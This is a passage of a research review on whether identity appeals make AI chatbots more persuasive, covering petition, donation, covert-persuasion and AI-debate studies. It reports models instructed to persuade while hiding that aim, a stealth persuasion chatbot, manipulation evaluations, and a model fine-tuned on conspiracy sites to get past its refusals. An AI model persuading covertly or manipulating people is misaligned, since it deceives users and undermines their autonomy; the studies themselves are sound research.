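| Chatbot speaking as a partisan, disagreeing with the participant | Not tested | Not tested | About 0.7 points more moderation, could be zero |

The last column still provides some information about gains. If an own-group cue helped and an other-group cue hurt, a direct comparison would show the sum of the two effects, so a small difference suggests that both are small. In the national-origin study, the sum could be at most about 5 points. In the party experiment, it could be at most around 3 points, but the chatbot in that experiment persuaded hardly anyone.

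A bias warning could plausibly reduce a chatbot's persuasiveness more than an own-group label increases it. Many people regard AI as fairly objective, and most participants in the bias study who saw no warning had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics. People may therefore already trust an unlabelled chatbot almost as much as one labelled as belonging to their own group. A warning can take that trust away, while a claim to be on the listener's side could make the chatbot seem less objective. Some research on tailored messages found a similar pattern, in which a bad match reduced persuasion more than a good match increased it.

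A study of fact-checking offers some support for this. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, gave 705 Americans access to chatbots that relied on either left-leaning or right-leaning news outlets and framed their answers to match. When a chatbot correctly confirmed a true headline, trust in the headline rose by about one point on a five-point scale, and the chatbot's politics usually made little difference. The exception was in the first of two experiments, where trust in true headlines that were politically distant from the participant rose less if participants saw the chatbot as politically distant too than if they saw it as moderately close. Chatbots that seemed to share the participant's politics did no better than the moderately close ones.

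This looks like a loss without a gain, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of a chatbot's apparent side, because the two chatbots also differed in their sources and framing. In addition, the researchers relied on participants' judgements of how close a chatbot was to them, and couldn't randomise those judgements.

A direct test would add a group to the bias study who read that ChatGPT leans towards their own party. Other participants would read that it leans towards the other party, and the rest would read nothing about its leaning. If persuasion fell in both groups that were told of a leaning, people would be reacting to bias, whichever party it favoured. If persuasion rose above the level of the uninformed group only among people told that the model favoured their own party, that would be evidence that a model is more persuasive when it seems to be on the reader's side.

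Group cues may also affect which chatbot people choose to talk to. In their second experiment, He and colleagues let 293 people choose a fact-checking chatbot after seeing examples of the outlets each one used. 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot, and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Most persuasion experiments assign the chatbot, so they can't detect this effect. A model that appears to share someone's politics might change more minds because more people choose to talk to it, even if it is no more persuasive per conversation.

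## Do identity appeals work better when the aim is action?

Identity appeals may do relatively better when the aim is action, but mainly because facts about the issue do relatively worse. In April 2026, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues published two experiments in which models tried to get people to sign real petitions and give money to charity. Telling people that they were the sort of person who acts on their values produced more signatures than giving them facts about the issue, but so did every other strategy in the comparison, and the differences between strategies were small.

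Almost all the results so far come from studies in which participants reported their attitudes by moving a slider or ticking a box. Caffier and colleagues call this "cheap talk". An answer in an anonymous survey usually has no consequences, while a donation costs money and a signature puts a name to a cause. A technique that changes people's answers may therefore not change what they do. Caffier and colleagues' personalised donation appeals raised slightly more money than generic ones in one of two experiments.

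### Real petitions and real money

The two petition experiments gathered 17,950 responses from 14,779 people in the United Kingdom. In each experiment, a model talked with the participant about a petition from a real campaign group, such as Compassion in World Farming's petition to end the suffering of mother pigs. The model was told to persuade the participant to sign without revealing that aim. The control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic. Everyone then saw a pop-up window where they could sign the petition. Signing sent their name and email address to the petition's website.

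The first experiment, with 8,000 responses in September 2025, measured other actions. Participants could donate part of a bonus worth between 50p and £4, or earn the campaign group 3p at a time by doing a dull clicking task.

The second compared eight strategies and collected 9,950 responses in March 2026. About 1,000 people talked to a model using each strategy, and about 2,000 were in the control group. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table uses invented examples about a petition to keep St Mary's hospital open.

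| Strategy | What the model had to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and outrage with vivid images and talk of injustice | "Picture your mother waiting for that ambulance." |
| Implementation intentions | Agree on when, where and how the person will act | "When the window opens, will you fill in your name?" |
| Identity labelling | Build up the person's view of themselves as someone who turns values into action | "You're someone who acts when patients are at risk." |
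| Commitment escalation | Move from shared values to a stated intention, then to a pledge | "You said this matters, so would you put your name to it?" |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they'd feel if they did nothing | "How would you feel if it closed and you hadn't signed?" |
| Issue information | Give new facts and evidence about the issue | "The closure adds forty minutes to the journey." |
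| Impact information | Give evidence of what one person's action achieves | "Forty more names and the council has to debate it." |
| Combined | Read descriptions of the other seven and use any or none | Any of the above |

### Every strategy worked

Overall, talking to a persuasive model raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points, or about one extra signature for every five conversations. The combined strategy raised it by 23.7 points. Issue information raised it by 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies, although it was among the strongest for changing attitudes.

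Identity labelling did better than issue information at producing signatures, although facts usually do better than identity appeals. But appeals to regret, emotion and planning also did better than issue information, so the advantage wasn't specific to identity.

The experiment also couldn't rank the strategies precisely, because a yes-or-no outcome is noisy. If about half of the people in each of two groups of 1,000 sign, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 4.4 points either way. The 7.5-point gap between the combined strategy and issue information is larger than that, but singling out the lowest of eight estimates after seeing the results tends to exaggerate its distance from the rest. Two strategies in the middle of the range could easily swap places if the researchers repeated the experiment.

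The eight strategies' shared features may matter more than their differences. In all of them, the model discussed the petition with people for several minutes and had instructions to get a signature. The control group saw the pop-up without having discussed the petition. Even the weakest strategy achieved about two-thirds of the combined strategy's effect, so much of the gain may come from discussing the cause and asking for help, whatever else the model says.

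The combined strategy did worse than information alone in the *Science* study, where the outcome was opinion, but better than issue information here, where the outcome was action. The combined prompt also let models use planning, regret and facts about impact, so this result doesn't show that adding identity appeals to facts helps when the aim is action. If about half of people sign, detecting a 2-percentage-point benefit from adding an identity label to the same facts would take roughly 9,800 people in each group, nearly ten times the number who talked to a model using each strategy.

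*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to expect much from adding more psychological tactics. It reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, covering public policy, finance and health. Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a question. In one condition it had explicit instructions to use manipulative cues, and in another only the hidden goal. Participants reported their beliefs and then faced two decisions, one a commitment in principle and one involving money. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it succeeded. Manipulation is broader than identity appeals, so this evidence is only indirect, but it suggests that counting tactics in a transcript is a poor way to predict what people will do.

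### A self-image is not a shared group

Identity labelling draws on research by Christopher Bryan and colleagues into "invoking the self". In some of that research, they encouraged young children to help by talking about "being a helper" rather than "helping". The noun makes a single act evidence of what kind of person someone is. If a nurse has just agreed that she stands up for patients, closing the pop-up without signing seems inconsistent with that description.

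The label isn't in-group signalling, because it doesn't depend on the model or anyone else belonging to her group. The same words would work for an accountant, but "We nurses are all signing this" would not.

An appeal to what other nurses think could change her opinion of closing St Mary's, but the label gives her no reason to think the closure is a bad idea. If she thinks it is sensible, reminding her that she acts on her values should make her less likely to sign.

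None of the eight strategies tested this kind of group appeal. The petition study cites a review of collective action research by Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears, who identified three main drivers of protest and similar action: a sense of injustice, a belief that action will work, and identification with the group. Emotional activation covers the first driver and impact information covers the second, but none of the eight strategies covers the third. Identity labelling worked about as well as the other strategies, but that doesn't show whether "people like you are signing" would work better or worse.

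### Persuading the unconvinced and mobilising supporters

The petition study found no evidence that the strategies' effects on attitudes were correlated with their effects on behaviour. This is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because a correlation across eight strategies would have to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant. The ranking of issue information also suggests that they are unrelated, since it was near the top for attitudes and at the bottom for signatures.

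The researchers explain the split by distinguishing between persuading people who are unconvinced and mobilising people who already agree. Suppose 100 people hear about the St Mary's petition (the numbers are invented). Sixty already want to keep the hospital, but only 15 of them would sign without encouragement. One model persuades 20 of the other 40 to support keeping it, but none of them cares enough to sign. Another model changes nobody's mind but gets 20 more supporters to sign. In an attitude survey, the second model would appear to have had no effect, even though it raised signing by 20 percentage points.

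Facts about the issue are suited to changing opinions. But a supporter who hears a sixth argument for keeping the hospital open still has the same opinion and may not sign the petition. Planning, regret and labels are suited to getting people to act, because they help people do what they already believe in. This would explain why a strategy that barely changes opinions can still be useful to a campaign.

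*The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) tested chatbots with different personalities and found that feelings about a cause and donations to it can move in opposite directions. People who talked to pessimistic chatbots felt less affinity for the cause but tended to donate more.

All of these actions took little effort. Signing required a name and an email address, and the researchers warn that the results may not carry over to decisions such as whether to be vaccinated. A label may persuade someone to do a thirty-second task they already approve of without being enough to change a habit.

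### Facts about what a gift achieves

Information can also drive action. The expert comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues had already shown that AI could out-argue elite debaters. In its last study, they compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a British fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants chatted by text for about ten minutes, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The researchers told the AI to use only impact information, meaning concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

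Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points (pp) of the bonus, or about 21p per person, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6pp. An earlier version of the paper estimated 17.2pp for the AI (interval 11.3 to 23.1) and 6.4pp for the canvassers (interval 0.0 to 12.8). In that version, the AI raised more than the canvassers partly because a larger share of people donated and partly because donors gave about 13p more on average.

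So a prompt built on facts can have a large effect on behaviour. The petition study is more direct evidence of this, because the same models used both kinds of information and impact information did better than issue information. For example, "Forty more names and the council has to debate it" is a fact that gives people a reason to sign the petition but not to oppose the closure. The important distinction may be between facts that support an opinion and facts that support an action, rather than between facts and psychology.

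The donation study can't show that impact facts caused the AI's lead, because the AI also differed from the canvassers in speed, length and style. Participants rated their partner on all seven individual strategies from the petition study. The AI scored higher than the canvassers on every one, including identity labelling, which it wasn't instructed to use. The largest gap was 15.0 points, for helping people form a plan to donate. The gap was 10.3 points for impact information and smaller than that for identity labelling.

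These ratings have two possible explanations. Claude may have told people they were generous and helped them plan their gift while presenting the facts, in which case the conversations mixed information with an identity appeal. Or people who enjoyed the conversation may have given it high marks for everything, which is plausible because participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to.

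The effect on donations was no longer detectable about four and a half months after the conversations, when Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants from the donation study another £1 and the same choice in September 2026. In the earlier studies, by contrast, a small part of the AI's effect on attitudes remained after five to ten months. Fading matters less for a campaign that needs only one signature or gift, since people don't have to stay persuaded afterwards.

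### Is a verdict an opinion or an action?

Like a signature, a judge's verdict in an AI debate is a single choice at the end of a conversation, and it may have consequences that the judge can't undo after a change of mind. It also turns a degree of confidence into a yes or no. A four-point rise in a judge's confidence in an answer reverses the verdict if it goes from 48% to 52%, but not if it goes from 80% to 84%. Small effects on opinion could therefore decide close debates.

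In other respects a verdict is more like an opinion. The judge has to say which answer is correct and ideally starts out undecided, so each debater has to persuade the judge and has no supporters to mobilise. The judge also can't agree and do nothing, as most people do with petitions. Identity labelling seems to help mainly by getting people who already agree to act, and a judge has to return a verdict anyway.

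A debater could still use a label to influence what the judge believes, for example by saying that a fair-minded person would reject the other side's case. But its opponent can say the same thing, and a judge who wants to be fair-minded still has to work out which side is right.

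## Do the findings carry over to AI debates before a judge?

The findings probably carry over in part, but nobody seems to have tested identity appeals in a debate before human judges. In one-to-one conversations, such appeals add little to the persuasive effect of facts. This small effect could matter more in a debate, where both sides have facts. If the two cases are about equally strong, an identity appeal could decide the outcome. But the opponent can expose the appeal or make the same one.

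### How a debate differs from a persuasion experiment

| Difference | Persuasion experiment | AI debate | Likely effect on identity appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Nobody answers the model | A second model answers | Weaker if the opponent exposes or copies the appeal, but more decisive if the facts cancel out |
| Task | Give an opinion | Work out which answer is correct | Weaker, since group loyalty is a poor reason for a verdict |
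| Outcome | A number from 0 to 100 | A choice between two answers | Stronger when the judge is undecided, because a small push can change the verdict |
| Attention | The researchers pay for it | The judge's job requires it | About the same, and much stronger than in everyday use |
| Subject | Mostly political issues, which mix facts and values | Usually a question with a correct answer | Weaker on questions of fact, stronger on questions of value |

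The evidence is strongest on attention and on listeners who know the speaker wants to persuade them. A few debate experiments also show how much an opponent's reply matters, but only for evidence-based arguments.

### Guaranteed attention

Outside experiments, people rarely have to listen to a chatbot's arguments. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them.

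Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured the difference in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot platform they had built. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided the participants into three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end, participants in one of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

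| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in an imagined vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month (pp) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create openings. Low exposure was only part of the problem. Among people who received at least one covert argument because of their assignment, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert arguments were also weak because they were brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version.

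Neither obstacle exists in a debate, where the judge has to read two full cases on the question. Users of the covert chatbot also became slightly less willing to keep using it, but a judge can't switch to another chatbot because a debater is pushy. The open conversation is therefore the better guide to what a debater could achieve before the opponent replies. But it is a guide only to persuasion in general, because Velez and colleagues did not compare identity appeals with facts.

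### A judge who knows that both sides want to win

In many persuasion experiments, the model hides that it is trying to persuade. A debate judge knows from the start that each debater is an advocate, which could make both debaters less persuasive.

Some evidence suggests that the loss would be large. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that used the information prompt from the *Science* study. Their opinions moved by 12.6 points with no notice and 13.1 points with a label identifying the chatbot as AI, but only 6.3 points when the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports a similar result with 3,208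 Americans. A brief warning that people can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively, cut belief change by 48% (interval 37% to 60%).

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) found no such loss in *Just the Facts*. Their participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, and an AI argued against it. The researchers told one group beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the conversation to another group as a debate with the AI. Neither change detectably weakened the AI's persuasive effect. Each group had about 130 people, roughly enough to detect a halving of the effect, but the study could easily have missed a loss of a quarter. Instructing the AI to persuade without evidence or arguments did make it substantially less persuasive.

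The findings may conflict because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice revealed a deception as well as an aim. Another possible reason is that Costello's AI had very strong evidence against most of the conspiracy theories, so people had less reason to discount it. Debaters argue openly, like Costello's AI, but the evidence on difficult questions may be less one-sided.

All these chatbots argued mainly from facts, so it is unknown whether knowing the speaker's aim weakens identity appeals more than it weakens factual arguments. It plausibly could, because a judge who expects tactics will probably spot one more easily in "as a fellow nurse" than in a figure for ambulance times.

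### When the facts cancel out

Suppose two models debate before a panel of nurses whether closing St Mary's would increase deaths from heart attacks in the town. Each debater makes 25 claims of similar quality. At the 0.30 percentage points per claim estimated from the *Science* study, each set of claims would move a judge by 7.5 points, but in opposite directions, so they would cancel out. If one debater also made an identity appeal worth 1 point, the judge would move 1 point toward that debater's side. This is an illustration, not an estimate of what would happen.

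Suppose also that the judges' leanings after hearing the facts follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. A judge above 50 votes for the debater making the identity appeal, and a judge below 50 votes for the other. The appeal changes the verdicts of judges who would otherwise have been between 49 and 50. Their share is

Φ(1/20) − Φ(0) = 0.520 − 0.500 = 2%,

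where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations above its average. A push of 0.43pp, the average gain from personalisation in the *Science* study, would change about 0.9% of verdicts.

The result depends on how many judges are close to undecided:

| Push | Average 50, standard deviation 20 | Average 50, standard deviation 10 | Average 20, standard deviation 20 |
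|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43pp | 0.9% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 1pp | 2.0% | 4.0% | 0.7% |

An identity appeal matters least when most judges already favour the other side, as in the last column, and most when the judges' views cluster midway between the two sides.

Cancellation removes the larger influence, so that only the identity appeal separates the debaters, but it doesn't make the appeal stronger. If the opponent had made ten more claims, it would have had a 3-point lead, enough to change about 6% of verdicts, while the identity appeal would still have changed about 2%. At this rate, a 1-point appeal has the same effect as only three or four claims, so an opponent with slightly more to say could make up the difference.

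The example's least secure assumption is that effects measured in one-sided conversations carry over to debates, where an opponent answers back. It also assumes that the effects of facts and identity add together, that everyone's views shift by the same amount, and that only one debater appeals to identity. Finally, it assumes the debaters' claims are equal, though the debater with the right answer should have better ones. The 1 point is a round number, and the 0.43pp includes the benefit of knowing people's own reasons, so the part due to identity could be zero.

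The field experiment provides a rough check on the conversion from opinions to verdicts. On the same bell curve, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations would change 14% of verdicts, but the open conversation changed 21% of imagined votes, so real votes may be more sensitive than the example implies. The check is only rough because the 0.36 comes from three questions, while the vote comes from only one of them, with neutral answers counted as votes against.

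An identity advantage can change a verdict from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. If the debaters defending the right and wrong answers are equally likely to have the advantage, these changes roughly balance, and average accuracy stays about the same. If the debater defending the wrong answer always has it, accuracy falls by 2 percentage points in the main example.

### What the opponent can do

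When a debater appeals to the judge's identity, its opponent can point this out: "My opponent keeps mentioning that you're a nurse because the evidence on heart attacks is weak." The debater could then lose more than the appeal gained. Warning people of party bias reduced persuasion by 28%. If the judge reacted the same way, the debater would lose 2.1 of the 7.5 points its facts had gained, twice what the appeal added.

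That calculation favors the opponent, because the warning in that study came from the researchers, while an accusation in a debate comes from a rival. A debater with the wrong answer can also make the accusation falsely, which gives it another way to win if judges punish anyone accused of pandering.

Presentation can still influence a judge when an opponent replies. In a study of cognitive biases in debate, Liu and colleagues found that rhetorical style moved the verdicts of 369 human judges by 8.6 percentage points (interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used it, but they did not test identity appeals. Model judges can respond to rhetorical cues too.

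The opponent can also make the same appeal, and the advantages then cancel, much as the facts did. If one debater calls itself an assistant for nurses, the other can do the same. If one argues from loyalty to the town, the other can say that loyalty means wanting the safest care for its people.

Some identity advantages are harder to copy. If a large majority of nurses oppose the closure, only the debater arguing against it can truthfully say that most nurses are on its side. A judge who already knows where nurses stand may favour that debater even if neither side mentions them. The opponent then has no tactic to expose and has to overcome a view the judge already held.

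### Judges who start with opposing beliefs

Researchers have tested debate with judges of this kind, although they sorted the judges by belief rather than by group. Early work, from Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal onwards, focused more on judges who lack knowledge than on those with a belief to defend. In 2024, for example, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges who could not see a text the debaters had read.

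Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 American judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question them. In another 448 sessions, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one answer, which was right about half the time. Judges gave an answer before and after each session.

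| Judges | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 percentage points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. The abstract's figures, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones, compare final accuracy after a debate with final accuracy after a single adviser. Much of the 15.2-point difference arises because single advisers made mainstream judges less accurate. The 4.7-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

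The study also directly measures how much the effect of one-sided persuasion shrinks when someone responds. The figures below are for mainstream judges, and the shares for debates are derived from the published percentages.

| Judge's first answer | Switched after hearing only an adviser who disagreed | Switched after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 13% |
| Wrong | 78% | 43% |

Adding an opponent made both sides less persuasive, but it weakened the side with the wrong answer much more. A lone adviser with the wrong answer talked 60% of mainstream judges out of a correct one, while a debater with the wrong answer did so with only 13%. The exact shares are uncertain because the adviser figures come from just 76 and 40 sessions and the same people judged several claims. Still, the drop is a good reason to doubt that the effects of one-sided persuasion are as large in debates.

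The debaters hardly used identity appeals, so this result doesn't show that debate resists them. The debaters received reference sources, and Rahman and colleagues found that presenting contradictory evidence was by far their most common strategy, while building rapport, encouraging empathy and telling stories were rare. An opponent with good sources can refute a false statement about masks, but it may do less well against "people like us have never trusted these masks", which contains no claim about how well masks work.

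*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested the approach on ten scientific and technological topics that are less political and that few people know well, such as mirror life. The researchers recruited people with correct and incorrect general beliefs about each topic to act as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated a specific claim without knowing what the judge believed. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028), but went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a conversation with a single adviser.

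Those percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate condition, so the margin of error on the final 57.6% is about 10 points either way. Debate improved the judges' answers, but it is not clear that they ended up more accurate than chance. Judges who were very confident afterwards were right more often. In a larger sample that included judges from the group experiments, 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or above were correct.

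Combining judges helped more. Pooling their verdicts, with more weight given to confident judges, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. A panel could also defend against identity appeals, but only if its members belonged to different groups. They would all read the same debate, so a line that pleased the nurses might irritate the accountants. The researchers didn't choose panels by social group, so they didn't test this.

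A much smaller study also suggests that people change their opinions less when they hear more than one side. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of people changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31% after talking to a balanced one. The study had only 83 participants in three groups, and a single balanced chatbot isn't the same as two debaters trying to win.

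### Questions of value

Both sets of debates with opposing beliefs used claims that are either true or false. Identity appeals should matter least on such claims, because the judge can be wrong and the opponent can show why.

Whether the council should close St Mary's is partly a question of values. Two judges who accept the same facts about ambulance times and costs can still disagree about how much extra money the town should spend to keep care close to home. An appeal to loyalty is not obviously a distraction here, since loyalty may be one of the things the judge has to weigh. The opponent can appeal to another value, but can't refute loyalty the way it could refute a false figure.

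When a question has no correct answer, it is also hard to say what it would mean for an identity appeal to mislead the judge, and researchers can't measure whether debate makes people more accurate. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) examined debates on subjective questions and found that the judge's prior beliefs played a significant role, but the judges were models. The best available evidence about people on such questions still comes from one-to-one persuasion experiments, where appeals to values were no more persuasive than facts.

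A partial solution is to debate the factual parts separately. A judge can first decide whether the closure would add forty minutes to ambulance journeys, and then decide how much that delay matters. An identity appeal can still influence the second decision, but separating the two makes it easier to see that the second is about values.

### What a direct test would need

The closest existing studies don't fully answer this question. Kim and colleagues randomised the party a chatbot claimed to belong to, but the chatbot had no opponent. Rahman and colleagues let some debaters see the judge's profile, but only when the judge was a model. Accuracy was almost the same with the profile (78.5%) as without it (77.3%). Even a larger difference would not have shown that identity appeals work, because a debater could also use the profile to choose better evidence.

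A direct test would use human judges from a known group and give both debaters a fixed list of facts. Researchers would randomise whether an identity appeal came from the debater with the right answer, the one with the wrong answer, both or neither. Comparing the two conditions with a single appeal would show whether an appeal changes verdicts. The condition with two appeals would show whether they cancel out, and a further condition could let the opponent point out the appeal.

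If a 1-point push changes 2% of verdicts, a study comparing debates where one side makes an appeal with debates where neither does would need about 9,800 judges per group, as in the petition example. Comparing an appeal by one side with an appeal by the other would double the gap to 4 percentage points, so the study would need about 2,450 judges per group if each judge saw one debate. Each group would still need more than five times as many verdicts as Rahman and colleagues collected in all their debates with human judges.

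## Will identity appeals matter more as models become more capable?

Greater general capability alone probably won't make identity appeals matter more, although nobody has measured this directly. Larger and better-trained models persuade more, but much of the gain seems to come from supplying more information, and the prompts built on identity appeals did worse with newer models. Identity appeals are more likely to become important if developers train models to persuade particular audiences. That training rewards whatever persuades the audience, and researchers know little about what models learn from it.

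### Bigger models and better-trained models

Researchers measure a model's scale by its training compute, the number of calculations used in its initial training. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 17 models, the largest trained with about 64,000 times as much compute as the smallest. The smallest moved opinions by 1.2pp, while Llama 3.1 405B, the largest openly available model, moved them by more than 8pp. Across the models, each tenfold increase in compute was associated with an extra 1.59pp of persuasion (interval 1.07 to 2.13).

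The trend was clear among the researcher-tuned models, which had all received the same further training. Among developer-tuned models, the trend was only 0.32pp, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so the data are consistent with anything from a decline to a rise as steep as the overall one. The compute figures are outside estimates.

| Model | Training compute (GPT-4o = 1) | Effect with information prompt (pp) | Effect with other prompts (pp) | Claims with information prompt | Claims with other prompts |
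|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 1 | 10.4 | 8.5 | 11 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 1 | 15.4 | 11.8 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 15.5 | 10.5 | 22 | 8 |
| Grok-3 | 12 | 11.8 | 9.0 | 35 | 13 |

Grok-3 made the most claims and probably used the most compute, but GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o were both more persuasive. The newer GPT-4o was 3.50 percentage points more persuasive than the older version, which is thought to be the same size. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this difference to training the developer added later. The fitted trend predicts a gain of 3.19 percentage points from a hundredfold increase in compute.

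The newer GPT-4o also made about eight more claims per conversation, averaged over the eight prompts. At 0.30 percentage points per claim, the extra claims would account for roughly 2.3 points, or two-thirds of its lead. Its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

It isn't clear that persuasion has kept rising since then. In the first two studies of the expert comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues found that mostly newer models moved opinions by 13.9pp with about 37 claims per conversation. GPT-4.5 had moved opinions by 15.5pp with 22 claims. The issues and participants differed, so this doesn't show that persuasion has plateaued. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which larger models persuaded more, possibly up to a ceiling.

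### Do the gains extend to identity appeals?

These figures all measure total persuasion, which could rise even if identity appeals contributed nothing. If personalisation continues to add about 5% to a model's effect, as it did in the *Science* study, a tenfold increase in compute would raise the gain from personalisation by 0.08pp (5% of 1.59pp).

Hackenburg and colleagues report the effect of personalisation for groups of models but not for each one. For models without extra persuasion training, the precision-weighted average of their estimates is 0.49pp for developer-tuned models and 0.14pp for researcher-tuned ones, which were mostly smaller. The difference is 0.35pp, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.89. More capable models may make better use of personal data, but the study doesn't establish that they do. Some of that data was people's own reasons, so a better model might be using it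 to choose better facts rather than to appeal to their identity.

The norms and moral reframing prompts also allow a rough comparison over time. In the second conversation of the first experiment, which used only the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, moral reframing was 0.25pp less persuasive than the basic prompt. In the third experiment, which added three newer models, it was 1.82pp less persuasive, a fall of 1.57pp (interval 0.36 to 2.78). Its shortfall in claims was also larger in the third experiment, but at 0.30pp per claim, the difference would explain only about 0.5pp of the fall.

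The norms prompt went from 0.21pp ahead of the basic prompt in the first experiment to 0.91pp behind in the third. This fall of 1.12pp could be due to chance, since its interval (−0.06 to 2.30) narrowly includes zero. A lack of facts can't explain it, because models made fewer than two more claims with the norms prompt than with the basic prompt in the first experiment, but nearly eight more in the third.

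The gap therefore moved in the opposite direction from what we would expect if greater capability made identity appeals more persuasive. But the basic prompt is a baseline that changes with the model. A newer model may be better at choosing a strategy when it is given none, and that strategy could include a well-placed appeal to the listener's values.

### Training a model to persuade

A developer can also train a model directly on what persuades people. This resembles AI debate, where training rewards winning, more than a general increase in capability does.

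The reward-model experiments in the *Science* study tested a simple version of this. Hackenburg and colleagues took 56,283 conversations from their first experiment and cut each one off at successive turns. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on these fragments to predict how far the participant's opinion would have moved by the end. In later experiments, this reward model chose each reply from 12 or 20 drafts.

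Using a reward model to choose between drafts raised persuasion by 2.32pp in the open-source models, from a baseline of 7.3pp. With it, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model became about as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. The average gain for developer-tuned models was only 0.63pp. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent drafts, so choosing between them would make less difference.

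Selection also added about one claim per conversation in the open-source models, but as calculated earlier, that would account for only about 15% of the gain. In GPT-4o, by contrast, extra claims could explain most of the gain from its developer's later training. Most of the gain from selection therefore came from something else, and identity appeals are one candidate.

The experiment gave identity appeals little chance to emerge. The reward model compared drafts written under the same prompt, so when a model had instructions to present facts, the reward model couldn't select a reply about what the neighbours think instead. Two of the eight prompts, the basic prompt and the mega prompt, did leave the strategy open. The supplement also lists strategy prompts only for models without fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned ones may have been free to choose their strategy too. But Hackenburg and colleagues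 don't report whether the selected replies in these conversations contained more identity appeals than the rejected ones.

The reward model was sometimes given the participant's age, party and other details, which allows an indirect check on whether it had learned to exploit identity. If it had, personalisation should have produced a larger gain with the reward model than without it. In the open-source models, the gain was 0.89pp with the reward model and 0.25pp without, but the difference could easily be chance (interval −0.46 to 1.74). In the third experiment, the gain was smaller with the reward model (0.35pp) than without it (0.77pp).

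*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, published in October 2026, compared two ways of training the model itself. Dalmiere and colleagues assigned 835 Americans to read texts on ten political issues, such as statehood for Washington, DC. One group read neutral texts and another read texts by GPT-4. The other three read texts by versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at successive stages:

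1. The model had learned to imitate conspiracy websites, which the researchers used to overcome its refusals to write persuasive text.
2. It had then also learned to imitate persuasive arguments.
3. It had then also learned from pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed people's minds more than the other. This is called preference optimisation.

Training the model to imitate persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimisation added 0.03, which was indistinguishable from zero. With about 175 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 0.2 standard deviations, so the study could have missed a useful gain. Both stages also used the same collection of arguments, so the model may have had little left to learn in the second.

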